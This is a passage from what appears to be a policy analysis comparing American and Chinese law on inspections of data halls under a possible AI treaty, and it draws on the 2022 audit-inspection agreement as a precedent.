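| Companies doing secret work | Facility clearance | Secrecy qualification for specified kinds of work |
| Controlled technology shown to a foreigner | Can be an export | Can be an export under the Export Control Law of 2020 |
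| Last-resort refusal | Presidential veto in the chemical weapons statute | Article 31 of the Foreign Relations Law of 2023: carrying out treaties must not harm sovereignty, security or the public interest |
| Company refuses entry | Government generally needs a warrant from a judge | Security agencies can authorize their own searches |
| Approving a treaty and changing the law | Two-thirds of the Senate, then both houses of Congress | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can do both |

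The American and Chinese systems are similar enough for the same facility agreement to work in either country. Both could allow inspectors to count chips while drives and screens stay covered. Each government also has a legal way to refuse, so American negotiators cannot treat the power to refuse under Article 31 as unique to China.

American and Chinese cloud companies differ in how far they can resist their governments. An American company can refuse entry and go to court, which may delay an inspection that the president wants. Chinese authorities could order a company to admit inspectors much faster, but they could just as easily order it to refuse them or change its records. China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations to support state intelligence work. American inspectors should therefore give little weight to a Chinese company's independence and rely on measurements they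 can check themselves. Chinese officials will have similar doubts about American providers that hold large defence contracts.

China's penalties are also harsher. The three American disclosure statutes that matter most to an escort carry up to ten years in prison. China's Criminal Law allows life imprisonment for illegally supplying state secrets to foreigners, and death in the gravest cases. A Chinese engineer would therefore have even more reason than an American one to cover anything doubtful and to want written instructions.

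American law is harsher on nationality than the Chinese laws described here, which restrict foreigners in general without singling out Americans. Congress has ordered the Defense Department to keep Chinese nationals, or at least people located in China, out of its cloud systems. Beijing could reasonably refuse to open an army data hall to inspectors while that ban stands. A fair exchange would cover the same few facts on both sides, such as the power ceiling of each closed hall, and would start only when both countries had made disclosure lawful.

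The two governments have settled a dispute like this before. For years China did not let American regulators fully inspect the work of Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2020 Congress passed a law under which those companies could be removed from American exchanges. The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors examined the audit papers in Hong Kong. That December the American audit regulator announced that it had complete access for the first time. China later dropped a rule requiring its own regulators to lead such inspections.

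This worked because refusal had a fixed and expensive consequence, and because the inspectors did not need to enter any secret site. Two weeks before the agreement, however, five large Chinese state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, which put their future audits out of the inspectors' reach. Under an AI treaty, an organization could similarly avoid inspection by moving work into an exempt hall just before the rules took effect. The treaty should therefore fix each side's list of closed halls, or at least their total capacity, on the day negotiations begin.

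Some preparation could start before there is a treaty. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two sides could begin by exchanging the legal texts that govern a visit to a commercial data hall and naming the office that would sign each permission.
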